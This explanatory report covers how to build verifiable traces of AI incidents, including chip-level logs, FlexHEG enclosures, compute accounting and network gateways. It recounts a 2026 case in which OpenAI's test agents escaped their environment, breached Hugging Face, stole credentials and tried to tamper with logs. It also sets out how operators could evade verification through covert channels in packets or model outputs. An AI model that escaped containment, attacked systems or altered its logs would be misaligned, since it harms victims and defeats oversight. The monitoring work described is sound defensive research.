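# Building detectable traces into AI systems before an incident

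## How past disasters came to light, and what an AI incident leaves behind

In the monitoring of weapons and industrial accidents, a signature is an observable trace that shows people outside an organisation or state that an event took place. A burning nuclear reactor leaves one because the wind carries its radioactive particles into other countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rarely leave anything comparable. A company can lose control of a system, or a thief can copy one, without anyone outside the building noticing. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to create evidence in advance: chips that keep records, checks on how much computing a data centre has done, measurements sent automatically to outsiders, and planted data that reveals copying. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 offers a standard for judging these proposals, since foreigners worked out from the signature alone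 that a reactor had failed, and roughly where.

### The alarm at Forsmark

Reactor four at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden began to sound for one worker after another. Staff at first assumed the leak came from their own plant, as Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse* recounts. They sent home everyone the plant could spare, but found nothing abnormal in the reactor buildings or the stacks.

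According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), word from Forsmark reached the institute at around ten o'clock. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast soon had raised readings too, and colleagues in Finland and Denmark confirmed the same there. At 12.15 the news reached the National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air filters. Its staff compared the amounts of different radioactive elements on the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions differ between a bomb and a reactor, and these indicated a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air over Stockholm had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one o'clock the researchers had ruled out every Swedish reactor and had a list of five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. That afternoon fighter aircraft collected samples over the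 Baltic, partly to exclude the remote chance that a nuclear-powered satellite had fallen out of orbit.

The same evening, TASS, the Soviet state news agency, put out a few sentences saying that an accident at Chernobyl had damaged one reactor and that a government commission was at work. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented and noted that it came after four Nordic countries had reported raised radiation. The Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident, although one at a plutonium plant deep inside the country in 1957 had reportedly contaminated a wide area.

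The Swedish readings may not have forced the announcement. Nobody mentions Sweden in the minutes of the session that the CPSU Politburo (1986), the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party, held that day. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, wanted a statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Viktor Chebrikov, who ran the KGB, observed that only a small circle of people knew. Anatoly Dobrynin, for many years the ambassador in Washington, then remarked that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. It is impossible to say how much his remark swayed the others, but it suggests that a signature can influence a government before any foreigner has reported it, if the government expects foreigners to see it.

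The fallout was effective evidence for several reasons. Its release didn't depend on anyone's decision, so nobody could withhold it. It crossed the border, so other countries needed no treaty or inspector to obtain it. Any laboratory with a filter and a detector could measure it, which let four countries compare results instead of relying on one country's. It was also hard to explain away, because the mix of elements indicated a reactor and the path of the air indicated a region.

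Someone still had to read the measurements. Radiation had begun to rise at some of Sweden's 25 permanent measuring stations on 27 April, a day before the alarm, but the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection started collecting their data systematically only on the 28th. Even when outsiders detect an accident and have a fair idea where it happened, the government concerned may not admit to it. In March 1987 five West European countries measured raised radioactivity, and West German officials suspected an accident at a Soviet nuclear plant. TASS called the charge a "provocative fabrication", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tass Denounces Reports of Soviet Radiation Leak*. Thirty years later instruments across Europe picked up a plume of radioactive ruthenium. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) describes an analysis that traced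 it to an accident in the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel in southwestern Russia. An earlier report had singled out the Mayak plant there, but Mayak and Russian officials deny responsibility.

### What AI incidents leave by default

Four kinds of AI incident cover much of what a foreign government or a regulator would want to know about: a concealed large training run, stolen model weights, an AI agent acting outside its developer's control, and serious misuse of a deployed model. Any proposed trace can be judged by which of these incidents it would reveal. The incidents differ a good deal in the evidence they leave by default.

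Training turns data into a working model, and for the largest models it occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A training run is concealed when a company or state hides it from people entitled to know about it, perhaps because it exceeds an agreed limit. The operator holds the detailed evidence in the logs of its own machines. Others hold fragments of evidence. The chip seller has invoices, the power company has meter readings, and a satellite may pick up a large building with extensive cooling equipment. These fragments are better evidence that a big computing site exists than of what it computes, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions instead.

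Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Theft leaves the developer's own copy in place. The developer may find an unexplained transfer in its network logs, if it keeps such logs and someone reads them, but it can't see what the thief then does with the copy on private machines. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested ten AI incidents against a set of criteria for deciding when a case needs an international response. One weakness they found is that a developer can observe the theft of weights, or a model helping with a weapon, without seeing the harm that follows. The harm happens outside the developer's systems, so no single party sees both the cause and the result.

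An AI agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, such as running programs or using websites, with little supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control strictly, as the point at which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. A looser definition is more useful for thinking about traces, since an agent may exceed its authority for days only because nobody is looking, and stop as soon as somebody does. The developer holds the record of the agent's actions and often of its written reasoning, while outsiders have traces only if the agent touches their systems. The paper also lists seven warning indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Most are of little help to a foreign government without access to the developer's records, where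 an observer would look for them.

Serious misuse of a deployed model means that a customer or member of the public uses it to do grave harm. The provider holds the conversations, while victims, hospitals or the police hold the evidence of injury, so somebody has to connect the two. If the weights are open, meaning that anyone may download them, the user can run the model at home and the provider has no record of the conversations. Some misuse also has no single event to detect. Gomez and colleagues cite the case of xAI's chatbot Grok, which users employed to generate about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. One image might count as a minor incident, and the severity becomes clear only when someone adds them up. The same paper points out that a threshold for reporting incidents is useless if it depends on data that no one holds, which applies equally to thresholds in incident-reporting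 laws.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an incident of the third kind, an agent outside its developer's control, tested these default traces in practice. The victim was Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The company published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. Earlier that week its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise, had flagged an intrusion into its production systems. The company had a log of more than 17,000 attacker events to analyse. The commercial AI models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on their own machines. With that model they reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

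They could tell from this evidence that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was, which model powered it, or even whether that model was a manipulated commercial one or an open one.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length from a fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The timeline is so detailed partly because of luck. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs, which it could match against its platform records. The logs were on a machine outside Hugging Face's systems that the agents were using as a base.

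OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source on 21 July. It had been testing their hacking ability in what it believed was an isolated environment. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the steps by which it found out:

- On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July a security tool alerted its staff to unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face.
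- On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. It added that an OpenAI hostname, and the same outside account, appeared in its own evidence.

The attribution came from matching two sets of records, one from each side. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached the site until a week later. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

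Hugging Face could perhaps have identified the source unaided from the hostname in the intruder's traffic. But a hostname is weak proof, since intruders routinely work through other people's systems, and only OpenAI could confirm which models were running and what its researchers had asked them to do. The later outside review also depended on OpenAI, which gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, and defined the week they were to examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings, including that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. An agent's own records are therefore an uncertain basis for reconstructing what it did, unless someone has protected them from the agent.

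Compared with Chernobyl, the incident had only part of a signature. The trace was involuntary and crossed from one organisation into another. However, only the victim and a few other companies could read it, and it did not show them its origin the way fallout and wind had shown the Swedes within three hours. It also existed only because the agents broke into a company that was monitoring its systems. Had they done equal damage inside OpenAI's own network, no outsider would have had any record. The security technologist Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, which he thought would cause an international crisis. In such a crisis, outsiders might never get the developer's half of the evidence.

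### Hashes, signatures and seals

A deliberately created trace is of little use unless outsiders can tell whether anyone has forged or edited it. Most proposals rely on the same few tools for this.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file to match. The hash does not reveal the file's contents, so a data centre could give an inspector the hash of each day's log and keep the log itself secret. If a dispute arose a year later, the data centre would hand over the log, and the inspector would recompute the hash to see whether anyone had changed the text since. The check detects only changes made after hashing, so a log that was false when the operator wrote it will still pass.

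A digital signature shows who issued a message, and is unrelated to the signature left by fallout. The sender computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. A laboratory might sign an incident report so that a regulator can confirm where it came from and that nobody altered it on the way.

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software, location or activity. For example, an AI chip might use a key that the manufacturer built in to sign its serial number and the hash of the program it is running. Anyone relying on the attestation has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key.

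The remaining terms concern physical and electronic protection. A tamper-evident device is built so that interference leaves a mark an inspector can find, like a numbered seal on a cabinet door that can't be restored once someone cuts it. A tamper-proof device is built so that interference either fails or disables it, like a payment terminal that erases its keys when someone opens the case. Tamper-evidence is the more modest aim, and it works only if somebody inspects the device.

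### Verifying a rule and revealing an incident

The proposals for AI fall into four families. The first places the record inside the AI chip or inside a sealed enclosure around it. The second, compute accounting, works from outside the chip. A verifier (the party doing the checking) tests whether the workloads that a prover (the party being checked) has reported add up to all the chip-hours the facility could have supplied. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The third family covers telemetry, the automatic sending of measurements from a device to someone elsewhere, and legal duties to keep logs. The fourth is canary data, distinctive planted material whose later appearance or use shows that somebody copied it, trained a model on it or gained access to it.

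Most of these ideas began as ways to verify rules on AI development, such as a cap on the size of training runs, rather than to expose accidents. Verification, which states have accepted in some arms treaties, starts with a declaration. The prover has said which chips it owns and what they are doing, and the verifier knows where to look and what would count as a breach. Revealing an incident starts with no declaration and no suspect, and sometimes the responsible party has not noticed anything itself, as happened at OpenAI between 13 and 19 July.

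An outside body with a perfect account of the chip-hours used in OpenAI's research systems that month would probably have found a declared security test and totals that balanced. The agents broke into another company without breaking any rule about computing. With a concealed training run, detecting a breach of the computing rules is much closer to detecting the incident, because the hidden run is both. Even then, the accounts help only at sites the verifier knows about.

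Verification equipment can sometimes do more than its designers intended. The Swedish air filters used to identify a reactor accident on 28 April 1986 belonged to a network for checking compliance with bans on nuclear tests. They also worked for an accident because a filter collects radioactive dust from any source. A chip that records only how much it has computed captures far less. One that recorded enough to expose a theft or a runaway agent would also hold much that its owner would rather keep private.

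## Logs made inside the AI chip or its sealed enclosure

A data centre's ordinary logs are files on its owner's computers, so the owner can edit them. Several researchers have proposed keeping the record inside the AI chip, or in a sealed box around it, so that the owner can hold the record but can't change it without being detected. No published account describes an AI chip on sale that keeps such a log, though the newest chips already contain many of the parts needed for one.

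### How a chip could keep the record

The published designs differ in detail, but a log of this kind would take roughly five steps:

1. When the chip starts, permanent code in the silicon checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Firmware without a valid signature doesn't load. Engineers call this secure boot, and here it stops the owner from substituting firmware that keeps no log.
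2. The chip holds a secret key that the owner can't read. An entry signed with that key must have come from that chip.
3. Every so often the firmware computes a hash of what the chip is running, such as the program or the model weights in its memory.
4. The firmware writes the hash and the time into a new log entry, adds the hash of the previous entry, and signs the whole.
5. Months later an inspector collects the log and compares it with what the owner declared. The owner produces the programs or weights that it says were running, and the inspector checks that they give the logged hashes.

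Three entries are enough to show why the link to the previous entry matters. Suppose the chip makes one entry a night (real hashes are far longer than these):

| Entry | What the chip was running | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: program A | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tuesday: program B | 7c1e | 40ab |
| 3 | Wednesday: program A | 40ab | e952 |

The owner declared only program A and wants to hide that it ran program B on Tuesday. If it changes B to A in entry 2, the entry's hash no longer matches 40ab, the value stored in entry 3, and the chip's signature on entry 2 fails. If the owner deletes entry 2, the two remaining signatures are still valid, but entry 3 refers to an entry that nobody can produce. To repair the chain, the owner would have to write a new entry 3, but it doesn't have the key to sign one.

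Deleting entry 3 from a three-entry log is harder to detect, because the remaining two entries still form a valid log. One remedy is a counter in the chip that can only go up. An inspector who finds the counter at three but only two entries knows that one is missing, though not what it contained. Another remedy is to send each new hash to a server that the owner doesn't control.

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

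Much of the later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a large language model of the time. The paper is about verification, specifically how one government could check that a company or another government had not broken agreed rules when training a model.

In Shavit's design, the chip records pieces of the model. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights, which change during training. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip, copies its share of the weights into the owner's storage and keeps a hash of the copy. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights beforehand.

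One share of the weights reveals very little about the model, but it is the almost exact product of one run's data, settings and random starting point. The owner therefore has to account for every logged hash with a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and intermediate weights that led to it. The inspector then tests whether the transcript does produce that hash. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original and might not reproduce it exactly, so Shavit looked to methods that repeat only parts of it, on computers that both sides trust. The paper lists how well such a test would resist a forged transcript as an open problem.

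The design also requires inspectors to visit the chips, confirm their serial numbers, read their logs and look for tampering. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's defences, but Shavit expected most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample, because a large training run uses many chips and finding one incriminating chip is enough.

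How large a sample? Let *q* be the chance that a single random inspection finds evidence. It equals the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip logged at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. The chance that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To catch the run with probability *p*, the inspectors therefore need

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

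In one of the paper's cases, an owner has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and carries out a run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Spread over a year, the run would occupy 314 chips, or 0.3 per cent of the stock. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one in a 30-day monitoring period. The chance that an inspected chip reveals the run, *q*, is therefore just under 0.3 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of catching the run takes 771 inspections a year. Larger violations take fewer inspections to catch. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would occupy only ten chips and take about 24,300 inspections, while one for a projected trillion-parameter model would occupy about 4,000 chips and take 60.

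A snapshot taken before a run passed the legal limit does not prove a violation, because the owner might have stopped the run at that point. The guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the limit.

Shavit also estimated that, in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The comparison made the idea look practical, but the estimate dates from 2023. The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the number of chips in the world and falls as training runs get bigger.

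Two of the paper's own reservations are more serious than the arithmetic. The first is that firmware can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips whose owner had agreed to monitoring. The second reservation is that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features.

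### What current chips supply, and what is missing

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out six independent ways to verify compliance with rules on AI, one of which relies on features inside the chip. The only feature this method requires is secure boot, which must be at least tamper-evident and have a key that the owner can't read. The method would also benefit from confidential computing, a set of chip features that keeps a workload secret, even from whoever runs the machine, while letting outsiders confirm which code is running.

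Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 chip checks its firmware and attests to its own state. Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip during manufacture. At start-up, a series of small processors on the chip start in order, and each piece of firmware must pass a signature check before it runs. The chip then derives a second key from its built-in secret and from measurements of the firmware. It uses this key to sign an attestation containing 64 records, which hold hashes of items such as firmware and configuration. The customer's software compares these records with reference values from Nvidia and, if they all match, can treat the chip as genuine and unmodified.

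This supplies the verified start-up, the device key and some of the hashing. It is not a log, because the attestation describes the chip's own software on request and contains no history of the programs and models that customers have run.

The slowdown from this protection is now small enough for ordinary commercial use. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with the protection on and off, on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-configured software, a finished model answered requests about 1 to 3 per cent more slowly with the protection on. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the chips constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

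They also found that in protected mode Nvidia switches off its detailed profiling tools and restricts its fine-grained timers, because these might leak secrets. An outsider therefore could not simply use those tools to build an activity log. Trusted software on the protected side would have to do the recording.

Until recently, confidential computing was limited in scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as confined to single AI chips, but the eight-chip measurements show that this is out of date. Nvidia's newest system puts 72 AI chips in one rack, and the company's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the protection across the whole rack. Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) told a conference in June that the company also had a solution for several machines working together. They said problems remain, including how to bind dozens of separate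 components into one trusted system so that an attacker can't substitute a different part. Frontier training runs use many thousands of chips, so a verifier would need that binding to hold well beyond one rack.

The main thing still missing is software that can certify a workload. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the owner declares with each job whether it is training a model or running a finished one, and where in memory the weights and data will be. Trusted software on the chips checks the declaration against what the job does and signs a certificate. A certificate might confirm that a model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model produced a given text from a given input.

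The owner might still throw an awkward certificate away. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose that, which can work together:

- The chip keeps a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, for example by burning a tiny fuse for each.
- Each certificate states how many chip-hours the job took, so a missing one leaves hours unexplained.
- The chip limits its own functions unless the verifier regularly confirms receipt of its certificates.

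Checking the declarations is the difficult part, because an owner could disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless output or slip chips without the logging software into a cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that chips check one another's certificates before they exchange data, but they list detecting disguised workloads as an open research problem. They also doubt that current chips' security features are robust enough for use between hostile states.

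A foreign government has a further reason for caution because most of the H100's security system is closed to inspection, so it has to take much on Nvidia's word. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the system works from intercepted messages, patents and the parts of the code that Nvidia publishes, and could not determine which of two internal processors carries out the attestation. The problem is worse if the chip's designer belongs to the other side. Inspectors might have to take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the declared design. They would also have to search the design itself for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues consider such an inspection possible. Inspectors could speed it up by examining many layers and chips in parallel, but at significant extra expense.

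### FlexHEG: a second chip that watches the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, move recording from the AI chip to a smaller chip beside it. The concept comes from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

The guarantee processor is a smaller chip that shares a secure enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. It monitors what enters and leaves the AI chip, checks this against a rule and signs a statement of the result. For example, the statement might confirm that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without giving the actual number. The owner can also configure the processor to block workloads that break a rule.

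The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-proof, as described earlier. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for establishing what a chip has done, and suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. This kind would be enough for investigating incidents. A tamper-proof enclosure is needed when the device has to enforce rules on future use. Its walls might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if anyone cuts it. The device would then wipe its secret keys and perhaps destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses inside it.

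Either kind of enclosure has to let heat escape through its wall, and an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts. Chips also fail, and a technician has to break the seal to replace one.

The guarantee processor could sit outside the AI chip's data path and take measurements by, for instance, reading the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", in which all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer it can read, on their way to the AI chip. With an interlock, the measurements don't depend on understanding or trusting the AI chip's inner workings. They also cover data moving between chips, which matters because a single chip in a large training run appears to be doing only routine matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card because companies other than the chipmaker can build and install one.

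The interlock makes it possible to count operations across many chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by having each guarantee processor keep a list of how many operations each chip contributed. The list travels with the data, and the receiving processor keeps the higher figure for each chip instead of adding the totals. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

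A developer could try to cheat by passing off the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. The suggested fix is to log a hash of all data from outside, then either have an auditor vouch for it or make the developer wait some months before using it.

Petrie and Aarne mention an option especially suited to incidents, in which the device stores a detailed log locally and releases it only if something goes wrong, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They estimate that describing one AI chip's work takes roughly ten kilobytes a second, or less than a gigabyte a day. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second, so each device would have to keep its own part of the record and investigators would have to put the parts together. The rule for when investigators may open the log would need as much care as the hardware. For example, nobody would have known to ask for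 the log in the week before OpenAI connected its own security alert with the break-in at Hugging Face.

An owner who lets such a device see everything will want proof that it isn't passing secrets to a rival. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, makes the absence of covert surveillance channels part of the specification. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to check for them:

- The makers publish the design and the checking code, and the owner compares the design with scans of randomly chosen chips.
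- The makers use reprogrammable chips, whose uniform structure makes physical inspection easier and whose configuration anyone can audit.
- Guarantee processors from different manufacturers carry out the same instructions, and the device compares their answers.
- Updates and permits arrive over a one-way link, which physically can't carry data out.

In normal use, the only output would be a short signed certificate, and the owner could decide whether to share it. Scanning a sample of the chips seems sensible, but it gives statistical confidence at best. Scanning destroys or removes the sampled chips, so the owner never installs the ones it has examined most closely and has to trust that the rest are the same. Whether rival governments would accept that level of confidence is partly a political question.

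### How close any of this is

The state of the different parts in late 2026 is very uneven:

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed attestation of a chip's firmware | Product |
| Confidential computing across several AI chips | Product |
| Signed records of a training job, made with those features | Limited early software |
| External device that monitors an AI chip's power use | Prototype |
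| Hashes of model weights, logged by firmware at random times | Paper design |
| Certificates covering everything a chip runs | Paper design |
| FlexHEG with an interlock and secure enclosure | Paper design |

Nvidia's current flagship, a 72-chip rack with the confidential computing features, is in full production. The early software comes from companies such as Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. As Petrie and Aarne describe EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the hardware sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs whatever code and data the developer loads afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. However, developers don't have to use the software, so a company with something to hide would leave it off.

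In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. Workload attestation good enough for regulators, proof of training, on-chip metering and FlexHEG were all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The power-measuring FlexHEG prototype is a partial exception, though it takes its measurements from outside and has no interlock. Some chips already count their own operations, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a log because they were designed for debugging and people can access them through the firmware.

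Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. Petrie and Aarne put the total at 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, if the guarantee processor is part of the AI chip or its circuit board. Half or more of that time may be spent waiting for older chips to drop out of frontier use. If engineers can easily add the device to existing machines, it might take two to four years. A serious outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small by the industry's standards.

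These figures come from people who favour the idea and who describe them as rough guesses. They originally aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. By their estimates, a manufacturer that started on an integrated design in January 2027 would finish the transition in the second half of 2030 at the earliest.

### Which incidents the log would show

These logs are best suited to detecting a concealed training run. The run leaves hashes on every chip it uses that has the logging feature, and the owner has to explain them. But the evidence appears only when somebody inspects the chip or receives its certificates, and a run on undeclared chips without the feature would leave no entry.

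Chip logs are much less suited to detecting stolen weights. A thief can copy the weights from storage without using an AI chip, so the victim's chip logs would look normal. If the thief's chips had logging firmware, they might record a hash of the stolen model when they ran it, but somebody would still have to compare that hash with the original's. Any change to the weights also changes the hash, so a little extra training would be enough to prevent a match. FlexHEG could help more by restricting who can use the weights than by logging their use, since its guarantee processor can encrypt weights so that only approved devices can read them.

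If an agent were outside its developer's control, the log would show that a known model was running, which the developer would already know. The agent's commands mostly run on ordinary processors, which the AI chip's log does not cover. An undeclared entry would appear only if the agent started its own training run or set up a copy of itself on other chips with the same logging.

The certificates Baker and colleagues describe could still have helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. If they covered inputs and outputs, OpenAI could have matched the commands Hugging Face recorded to a particular model and the instructions it had received. Keeping the record in hardware would also have mattered, because the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

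The same difficulty is greater with serious misuse. A certificate could prove that a model gave a certain answer to a certain question, which might be valuable in court, but not whether the person who asked went on to hurt anyone. On the chip, computing a dangerous answer also looks much like computing a harmless one.

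## Accounts of computing use checked from outside the chip

An inspector who relies on a chip's own log has to trust whoever designed the chip. Compute accounting instead takes its evidence from separate equipment and compares a data centre's declared work with the chip-hours the site could have supplied. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of those chip-hours, the site had little capacity left for anything undeclared.

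### How the account adds up

Baker and colleagues describe several versions of the method, which follow roughly the same sequence:

1. The prover declares which AI chips a site holds and what they ran, including the models, data, code and results. It can keep the details on its own premises and give the verifier only hashes.
2. Separate devices record evidence while the chips work. A network tap copies or hashes the data passing along a cable, and an analog sensor measures something physical, such as electric current.
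3. The verifier picks a random sample of the declared workloads and reruns them on machines both sides trust, to check that the declared results are genuine.
4. The verifier converts the verified work into chip-hours and compares the sum with the total the site could have supplied.

The conversion in step 4 is harder than it sounds, because chips rarely work at full speed. Their utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed they achieve on useful work, ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies work out each customer's computing by multiplying peak speed, utilisation, active time and number of chips. An account of a whole site can run the same formula backwards:

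chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose a chip can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its peak, and a developer declares a training job of 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The job takes 5 million chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation, which is common in training, and 6.25 million at 40 per cent. If a verifier assumes 40 per cent when the developer achieved 50, the developer could use 1.25 million chip-hours for something else without being detected. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent when the developer achieved 40, an honest developer will be unable to account for 1.25 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but achievable utilisation and offering technical help to companies that fall short of it.

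The verifier can depend less on this guess by estimating the number of operations from the electricity the chips use, or by matching the pattern of each chip's power draw to the declared workload and counting the hours that fit.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp trading traffic. In an AI data centre, taps between individual chips would expose most of the computation, but the strongest version of this approach would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Taps on the cables that connect the site to the outside world handle much less traffic.

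Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), chose the outside cables. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Its purpose is to stop a prover from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. It does so in four steps:

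- **Cleaning.** Each packet of data has a header with fields that the sender can choose freely, and a cheat could hide a message in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. The prover and verifier each commit to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway uses the combination, so neither side controls the result.
- **Retiming.** The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
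- **Hashing.** The gateway hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, along a separate optical fibre.
- **Cross-checking.** A passive splitter, essentially fused glass that divides the light, gives the prover a copy of that signal. The prover recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else went out.

The splitters let each side watch the other's components, so the two never have to agree to trust the same processor.

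The prover stores the original data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must send the matching data to a secure facility, along with whatever is needed to rerun the computation. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however large the site.

Hashing very short messages could reveal their contents to the verifier. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up each token the model wrote. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

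Nobody has tested the complete device in hardware, and most of the paper's figures are estimates. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built header-cleaning devices that work at 100 gigabits a second. A year's output from a site with 100,000 chips would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

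The design assumes that guards and inspectors have closed every other way out, including radio and power-line signals. It focuses on sites that answer customers' requests, whose outgoing traffic is fairly regular. The paper leaves it to others to rerun the work, decide whether it was legal, and find undeclared data centres. The gateway does not prevent secret computing inside the site. It makes the results hard to get out, but a result that fits into a few bits could still escape.

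The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A rerun may not reproduce an answer exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out of the site in under three days. The estimate assumes that the whole site is busy and that the attacker controls every answer.

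### Power meters and other sensors

Sensors are easier to add to existing data centres, and recent results from sensors near the chip are encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned how the supply current behaved during the declared work, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating.

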